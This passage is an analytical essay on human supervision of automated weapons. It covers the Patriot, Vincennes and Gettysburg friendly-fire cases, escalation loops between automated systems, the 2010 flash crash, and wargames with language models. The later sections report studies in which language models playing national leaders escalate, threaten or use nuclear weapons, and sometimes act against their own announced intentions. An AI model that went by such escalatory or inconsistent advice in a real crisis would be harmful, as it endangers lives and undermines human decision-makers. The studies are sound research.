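Approval of a mission works on a longer timescale. In its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, the United States compares a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same ground. The comparison is fair as long as the situation doesn't change after approval. If the two sides then agree a ceasefire, the United States counts an attack as "unintended" even though someone had authorised the target. To prevent the attack, a person must learn of the ceasefire, remember that the weapon is still out and reach it by radio. If jamming was the reason for using an autonomous weapon, the radio message will probably fail, and supervisors must rely on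 the weapon's expiry time. If permission lasts 40 minutes and the ceasefire starts after ten, the risk lasts for half an hour.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas and succeeded against eight, and probably the ninth.

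The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for that label, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide and not on those Iraq was known to have.

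The battery's crew had about a minute to check the label and little to check it against. The battery sent a coded query, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A simpler code that all coalition aircraft used might have identified it, but nobody had loaded that code into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications suite had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure.

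Waiting might have saved the aircraft. The British inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes.

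Accounts differ on the human role in the launch. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, implies in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The mode may have made little difference, because a crew with one label, one unanswered query and an instruction to trust the computer has the same grounds for approving a shot as for not vetoing it.

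After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they tried to require human approval instead of relying on a veto. Hawley says that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the computer labelled a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would then fire by themselves. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker picked up a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and the interceptor destroyed it.

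Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, published a different account, which The Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this account, operators mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. One battery had reported the "missile" to the command centre, which agreed, and seconds later a second battery detected it too. Each report made the other operators more confident. Three agreeing reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent, and crews with the same kind of radar, software and training can easily make the same mistake. In both accounts, nobody had a source that could have contradicted the system.

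Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, although Hawley reports that an army board had recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, which Patriot allows. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its own controllers' approval. This stopped the mistakes but also largely disabled the defence, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request approval. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the army had added checks on decisions to fire and was teaching trainees to question the computer's labels. But it had not substantially lengthened training,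 and operators still moved on before they became expert. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

Patriot looked far more reliable when its errors were counted per flight than per engagement. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one for every 20,000 flights, so a crew could watch the system for weeks without seeing a serious error. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, including the two against friendly aircraft. An error rate of two in eleven is far more relevant to someone deciding whether to allow a particular shot, though it rests on very few cases.

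The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that the automatic mode suited Patriot badly. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few harmless aircraft to confuse with them. But he doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably. An air-defence general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and they need time to understand what a system is doing if they haven't been controlling it. Adding controls doesn't solve either problem. Hawley adds that the automatic mode does have a proper use, because operators who intervene too much during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed.

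### The Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian patrol boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, found that the ship's Aegis system had supplied correct data and that the crew misread them (U.S. Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter.

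The false account persisted after the engagement. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, first told the public that the aircraft had been outside its usual corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was climbing, stayed in the corridor, and flew at between 400 and 475 miles per hour.

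Fogarty suggested that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The crew may have expected an attack and interpreted the numbers to fit. Greater trust in the machine might have saved the airliner. Under the example rule in the previous section, the system would not have fired, because the airliner was too high and, at no more than about 413 knots, too slow. The comparison is partly unfair because that rule was for missiles. A rule for stopping attacking fighters would have needed to cover a wider range of speeds and heights, which would have included the airliner's.

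The crews also had more time than in a last-second missile defence. The aircraft was 9 miles from the Vincennes when the missiles destroyed it, and at 400 to 475 miles per hour it would have needed 68 to 81 seconds to reach the ship. The Patriot crew had about as long. A minute is enough to ask for one more piece of information, but only if somebody still doubts the identification. For both the Vincennes and Patriot cases, some scholars also blame the senior officials and contractors who decided how the software was built. A frightened crew can easily misread some displays even when the data shown are correct.

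### Who trusts the computer too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The Patriot crews are a standard example. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject advice because it comes from a machine. Either can lead a supervisor to make mistakes, so it helps to know which supervisors are prone to each.

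Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias in 9,000 adults, using representative samples from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system, and the experimenters varied how competent the adviser sounded. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

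This loosely supports Hawley's complaint about short training. A course that teaches soldiers to operate a console, and tells them that it is nearly always right, could leave them at the level of knowledge where people trust too readily. The experiment is weaker evidence about actual crews, because its participants were members of the public who faced no incoming missile and had not spent months watching a system give correct answers. Both differences could change behaviour a good deal.

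### Friendly fire since 2024

In the best-documented recent case, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American fighters over the Red Sea in December 2024 during a Houthi attack from Yemen. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

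The jets were returning to their carrier, but the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back. They labelled the jets "unknown" and later took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's friend-or-foe equipment and in Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter. The operators did not know the identification equipment was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) adds that they had just come on shift.

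A fault in a ship's equipment can change what it means when an aircraft doesn't answer an identification query. Suppose a friendly aircraft normally fails to answer 1% of the time, while an enemy never answers. Silence is then 100 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. If a fault causes the ship to miss half of all friendly replies, silence is only about twice as likely from an enemy, which makes it weak evidence. A crew unaware of the fault will keep treating silence as strong evidence, and having them approve each shot separately won't correct the error.

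The navy held the captain responsible. Its investigation found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, but also that he had lost awareness of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people who might have objected did not do so firmly enough.

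Stopping the firing was slow as well. A lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed that the supposed missile was showing as friendly, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain, who could have ordered the ship to cease fire, did not do so for almost five minutes. By then both missiles had hit or missed. A late order could still have protected the third jet, so stopping a system is mainly useful for preventing its next mistake. The navy found that the identification problem affected other ships too, and has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

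Far fewer findings have been published on the 2026 war with Iran. On 2 March three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation. Unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, a pilot may have made the mistake, and the case is weak evidence about automated ground defences.

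On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet and that the full investigation was still open. The incident should not yet count as a failure of automation.

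### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The dispute about AI in this war is mostly about advisory software. Oliverio's report on the September hearing in Congress connects AI-enabled decisions with a deadly strike on a school in Iran, and its subject tags include the school at Minab and the Maven targeting software. This connection does not establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. An investigator would still need to determine whether it did, what data it used, what the person who approved the strike could see, and how long that person took.

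Whatever happened at Minab, the witnesses could be right that human approval may not be enough. Advisory software has a safe default in principle. But a reviewer who receives 200 proposals in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each, and checking whether a building is still in military use can take much longer. A commander can accept fewer strikes or add reviewers. If the commander expects all 200 answers by the end of the shift, the reviewer will probably approve some targets without examining them, as an overloaded air-defence crew would.

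### Whether supervision at machine speed is nominal

Hawley writes that the American requirement for "positive human control" over air defences has never been clearly defined, and that officials may consider it met if somebody is merely sitting at the console. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, makes a similar criticism in its title and examines the Patriot cases alongside three airliner shootdowns.

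The United States replies to critics that people exercise control by setting when, where and how a system may use force, and that they remain responsible for the result even if nobody steers the weapon. It also points out that taking control away from a person can prevent accidents, as when an air force system pulls up a jet that is about to hit the ground. This example supports the US position less than it seems to, because a false alarm in that system causes a needless climb, whereas one in air defence can kill an aircrew.

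The Tornado inquiry gives the American reply considerable support. It listed eight contributory factors, and people could have dealt with nearly all of them before the aircraft took off, by narrowing the missile criteria, loading the missing code, routing aircraft away from the batteries or training crews on false alarms. The United States paper draws a narrower lesson from the Patriot cases than the British inquiry did, concluding that operator error often causes such failures and that better training could prevent them.

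But the same list shows how control beforehand can fail. Although several organisations had weeks to fix the problem, each was responsible for only part of it and none saw the whole. Settings give people control only if someone with authority is responsible for each setting and knows the local conditions. Control at activation requires the crew to know which equipment is working, and the Gettysburg's new shift did not know this. Control by stopping the system can take minutes to work.

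Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, suggests that the setting matters more than the method of supervision. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but cannot replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. He is probably right that ground combat is harder. But the Patriot and Gettysburg errors happened in the air, among thousands of friendly flights. His own mistake in Afghanistan also resembles the F/A-18 case. All the reports he received agreed, he approved the shot, and it wounded two of his own men.

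When defences react in under a few seconds, humans supervise the shot in name only, and armed forces should say so and focus on getting the system's settings right. With a minute or more, a veto can be a real safeguard, but only if the supervisor has information from outside the system and permission to doubt the system. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm false in 1983, had some outside information and some freedom to doubt the alarm.

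An armed force could measure how many errors its supervisors prevent by planting false tracks in exercises and counting how often they stop the system from firing on one. If a crew stops two out of 50 such errors, its veto prevents 4% of them, and commanders should set the firing rule as if the other 96% will happen.

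## How automated responses can escalate a crisis

A supervisor who misses a false alarm normally causes one wrong shot. But if the shot hits something that belongs to a state with automated defences, those defences may fire back, and the first system may then fire again. *Escalation* is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. People also escalate wars without computers, but automation adds the possibility that the fighting grows beyond what either government wants before anyone has time to stop it.

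### Two systems that answer each other

Suppose states A and B have each programmed a system to answer whatever the other does. A's system responds with *a* times the force it has just received, and B's with *b* times. After one full exchange, in which each side has answered once, the strength of the response has changed by a factor of

g = a × b

and after n exchanges by gⁿ. If an exchange takes half a second and a person steps in after 20 seconds, there is time for 40 exchanges. With g = 1.2, the response has by then grown by a factor of

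1.2⁴⁰ ≈ 1,470

This can happen even if neither side's program is reckless. If each system answers with 10% more than it received, g is 1.21. It is also 1.21 if each system is programmed to reply in exact proportion but overestimates the incoming attack by 10%.

With g = 0.9, each response is 90% as strong as the one before, so the exchange dies out. After 20 seconds the response has fallen to about 1.5% of its original strength. The exchange still does damage before it dies out. The sum of the responses, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, approaches 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten times the first one.

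| Growth per exchange (g) | Person steps in after 5 seconds | After 10 seconds | After 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.015 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 45 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 38 | 1,470 |

Slowing the exchange works as well as having the person react faster. At five seconds per exchange, only four exchanges fit into 20 seconds, so with *g* = 1.2 the response only doubles. One side can also end the growth alone, since B can keep *g* below 1 by choosing a *b* smaller than 1/*a*. If A answers with 1.5 times what it receives, B has to answer with less than two-thirds of what it receives. But B doesn't know *a*, and it has to accept taking more damage than it inflicts.

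Many automated defences could never start an escalating exchange. The vehicle protection system Trophy shoots at incoming rockets, not at the soldiers who fire them, so two vehicles with Trophy could face each other indefinitely without triggering each other's defences. A loop forms only if each side's response meets the other side's criteria for a hostile act or hostile intent. For example, a ship's computer might point its fire-control radar at a doubtful track to get a better look. If the track is an aircraft whose software treats a radar lock as hostile intent, the aircraft might launch a missile that homes in on radars. The ship would then face a real hostile act and fire back, even though both machines had applied their rules correctly. An engineer with both sets of rules could find the loop quickly, but states generally keep such rules secret from each other.

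The model leaves out too much for the figure of 1,470 to be a forecast. It treats g as constant, although g would fall as ammunition ran out and might jump if a ship sank. It also measures everything on one scale, even though jamming a radio and killing a crew are different kinds of act. Its missiles arrive instantly, and each side only reacts to the last blow, with no plan of its own. The person who steps in stops everything at once, whereas the Gettysburg's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. The useful results are that growth depends on whether g is above or below 1, and that above 1 each additional second adds more escalation than the one before.

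### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already had an accident of roughly this kind, and investigators could reconstruct it from trading records. It began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets traders bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) analyses those records and quotes the official report by the staffs of two US regulators.

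At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Volume was high that afternoon partly because fast trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, whereas high volume normally means that there are plenty of buyers. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute ran at nearly eight times its earlier level. The program's selling target rose in proportion, so the more other traders reacted by trading, the faster it was set to sell.

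Meanwhile, offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and roughly 1,000 a few minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a 2010 speech by Gregg Berman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the pause worked without switching off the program that had started the fall. Giving buyers a moment to return seems to have been enough.

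Individual shares did worse, and they did so after the pause. Many firms had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast for them to tell a real fall from a data error. Each firm had its own automatic limits, which took effect at different times. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% in one minute and as much as 36% in the next, then rose more than 25% within five minutes. As Berman pointed out, buyers across the whole market had not put up $25 million between them to buy the shares at the 23% discount.

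The comparison with weapons depends partly on how much the fast traders were to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available offers ahead of slower traders. Berman likewise found that 17 such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in shares, about their usual proportion, and "did ride that wave down". So besides fast machines trading against each other, the crash needed a badly limited order and a large number of participants who sensibly protected themselves by leaving the market.

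After the crash of 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers that could halt the whole market. In 2010 the SEC added halts for individual shares, which paused trading in any share whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Within months about a dozen shares had been paused, and regulators were planning price bands to prevent extreme trades. Berman explained the value of a common rule by comparing traders to spectators in a stadium. Everyone can see if they all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand.

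### From flash crash to "flash war"

In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre, a specialist in military autonomy, argues that automated forces could set off a "flash war" as trading programs set off a flash crash, and that battlefields have no circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* develops this idea, arguing that escalation may always be the best immediate move for software built to win the present battle, just as selling into a falling market makes sense for each seller but ruins them all. It also calls the fast traders the "primary drivers" of the 2010 crash, which goes further than the findings of Kirilenko's team or Berman.

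Automated military responses could feed on each other as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash, but they would be harder to stop. Every E-mini trade passed through one company's computers, so that company could pause all E-mini trading at once. Two opposing armed forces share no such system, and no authority above them could order a pause that both would obey. Exchanges also cancelled the trades made at absurd prices, and Procter & Gamble's share price could recover because its business was unharmed. An attack that sinks a ship and kills 50 sailors can't be undone, and the crisis would not return to its earlier state.

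The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that combat has no central control and instead suggests a treaty in which states would agree on a measure of escalation, perhaps based on the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too quickly, breakers built into every side's systems would suspend offensive action and leave surveillance running. Even if states could agree on this, the number of combatants and fronts changes over hours or days, too slowly to trip a breaker during a 20-second exchange. The Center also recognises that an attacker could stay below the limit and still take what it wanted.

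An automated exchange of fire is in one respect easier to stop than a market crash. When one side's weapon stops firing, the other side's machine no longer has that fire to react to, whereas a trading firm that withdraws makes a crash worse by removing its bids. B can therefore apply its own circuit breaker without a treaty, although its forces are more exposed while the breaker is on.

### How quickly can real fighting escalate?

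Sceptics of the flash-war argument can point out that missiles are much slower than share orders. If two ships are 100 km apart and their missiles fly at 850 m/s, each missile takes about 118 seconds to arrive. If each side fires back only after it is hit, a full exchange takes nearly four minutes, so five fit into 20 minutes. With g = 1.2, the response grows by a factor of 2.5 over those five exchanges. In those 20 minutes, officers can talk to their headquarters, and governments may be able to use a hotline.

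Ammunition sets another limit. If a ship fires one missile in the first round and increases its fire by 20% each round, it uses up a stock of 100 in 17 rounds. The response therefore can't come near 1,470 times its starting value, though 100 missiles fired by mistake would be enough to start a war.

The flight-time calculation also depends on what triggers return fire. A system that responds to launches can fire back within seconds of an aircraft's radar detecting one, so several missiles may be in the air before the first hits anything. A commander can slow the exchange by requiring an impact, or a person's approval, before any shot at a launcher. The ship can still shoot down the incoming missile automatically.

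How dangerous a delay is for a nuclear-armed state depends on its forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to respond at once.

The best reply to the sceptics concerns automated cyber and electronic warfare, which an analysis for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation picks as the typical case of combat at machine speed. Flight time hardly matters there, and a jammer doesn't run out of ammunition. Such a clash may hurt nobody and still set off a slower, more dangerous one. Suppose two automated jammers respond to each other until one side's air-defence radars can no longer detect aircraft. The officers in charge know only that they have lost radar coverage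 during a crisis, which is also how an air attack might begin. They switch their batteries to automatic, which puts the next aircraft to approach at greater risk.

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird of the American research organisation RAND describes how such escalation could turn nuclear. In his example, set in the Baltic around 2030, NATO uses swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the coast, to help drive back a Russian invasion. NATO intends the attack as part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the same air defence and command networks. Moscow might therefore mistake the attack for the start of an effort to destroy those forces, and consider using nuclear weapons while it still can.

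Laird adds two effects that don't require an exchange between machines. A state that expects a sudden automated attack has a reason to strike first, even if no system has yet acted. And if one side reduces its attacks to signal restraint, the enemy's software may treat the lull as an opening. His essay offers arguments but no measurements, yet it identifies the more likely danger. With missiles and ships, a war seems unlikely to go from the first shot to disaster within seconds. It is much easier to imagine a fast clash in the electromagnetic spectrum or in networks that tired people then misread over the following ten minutes.

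### RAND's wargame with automated forces

RAND tested some of these ideas on human players in a wargame it published in 2020. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, who led the study, described it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody much caring, but the fighting spread until it killed people, and Wong said it was "a different game" from then on.

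RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This is a risky way to send a message, because it warns the opponent that its next move may trigger a response that nobody can stop. It may also work. Payne (whose own experiment is described below) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automation made nuclear threats more credible because it reduced human control. But the opponent can't see a software setting, so it has to be told about the change or infer it from how the weapons behave, and by then they may be firing. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly those of de-escalation, and that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones.

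A single game can show that a path to war is plausible, but not how often states would take it. The players were people, and no real firing software interacted. The scenario assumed machine speed, so the finding that speed caused trouble partly follows from that assumption. The players' use of autonomy settings as threats is better evidence, because nobody had told them to do it. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a later game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, designed to test safety rules for uncrewed craft. It gave the United States and China large fleets of them in the South China Sea.

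### Language models that play the decision-maker

Newer experiments give the crisis decisions to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experiments are therefore mainly relevant to what a decision-support system might recommend to an officer or a minister.

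Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early study in 2024, using five models: Claude 2.0, a chat version of Llama 2 and three of OpenAI's GPT models. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. It chose among 27 actions, with scores ranging from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each simulation ten times. All five models escalated at first, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. Peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, and violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers.

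Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, used the neutral version of the same game to test whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be a hard case. In one method, they lowered the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the other, they added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. They ran each version ten times.

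| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Request to weigh aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%, much less than the request to think about de-escalation did. The model took about six nuclear actions over ten runs of the unmodified game, and none with the de-escalation request. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but their results support only the narrower claim that one added sentence can more than halve the aggressiveness of the advice. The score counts only escalation, so a nation that gave up everything it wanted would do very well, and the study did not measure whether the nations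 reached their goals. Whoever writes such instructions is therefore setting policy, much like someone who drafts rules of engagement, and another office could write a sentence with the opposite effect.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is one of the few of these studies to include people for comparison. In it, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models simulated the same players. The game offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with the scenario.

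*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting.

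| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7% is a single case. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and only that player knew. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice picked a very high level of escalation, and Payne's main text attributes the final step to all-out war to these accidents, although some of the footnotes describe both wars as the model's choice.

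In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing.

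### Whether the models or the games are aggressive

League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but didn't get them. In their game, two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, disputed a border. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They suggest that the objective may matter more than any disposition in the model. Others blame the training text, which contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson say they can't tell which explanation is right from three cases with a few runs each.

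The largest study so far, by Jensen and colleagues, has a simpler design. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was deciding and how the situation was described. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 questions five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

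That looks inconsistent with nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games, but the two figures count different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average and had two players, which makes 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Repetition alone could therefore account for about half of the 95%. The rest must come from other differences, likely including an opponent who hits back, territory to lose and a defined way to win. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion about objectives, though their experiment is too small to confirm it. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only whether the goal is given and whether the moves come from a menu. These runs would be cheap, and should be done before anyone quotes a rate of nuclear use as a property of a model.

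Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often gives different answers to the same question. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For one model, DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. An officer who asked only once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that the next run might contradict it.

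The answers also depended on which country was deciding. Averaged over the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Real differences in doctrine may explain some of this gap. Sentences that called the crisis a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The study had no human answers for comparison, and developers have since released newer models.

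### What turn-based games can say about weapons that react in milliseconds

None of these experiments measures *a*, *b* or the length of an exchange between real weapons. Each turn in Rivera's game represented a day. Last-ditch ship guns and jammers don't use language models, which are too slow to produce an answer before a missile hits. The automated part of a fast clash runs on fixed thresholds or small classifiers, so a language model's tendency to threaten nuclear war has no bearing on whether a gun fires at a target moving at 500 knots.

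The games are more relevant to the decisions people make before and after the clash. Beforehand, an advisory system might recommend moving from weapons tight to weapons free, or giving a battery more autonomy to show resolve, as RAND's players did. Either change could raise g for every exchange that follows. Afterwards, a government may have minutes to decide whether a burst of automated fire was an attack or a malfunction. Payne's games come closest to that situation because they include deadlines and accidents that only one side can recognise. They give some reason to worry about a model advising under those conditions, but little evidence of what a minister would do with the advice, since no human received it.

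To learn about the fast, automated part of a crisis, a military would have to test the weapon software itself. Engineers could connect a copy of their own system to a simulated opponent, plant one false track, and record everything the system does that the opponent could take for an attack. Repeating the test with more and less aggressive opponents would show when the exchange grows and when it dies out. This would be one way to follow RAND's 2020 recommendation that planners evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems before using them. A state would still have to guess how strongly the opponent reacts (*a*), but it can measure how strongly its own systems react (*b*) and limit that by capping how much they may fire back before a person decides.

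## Limits on what a system may do without asking

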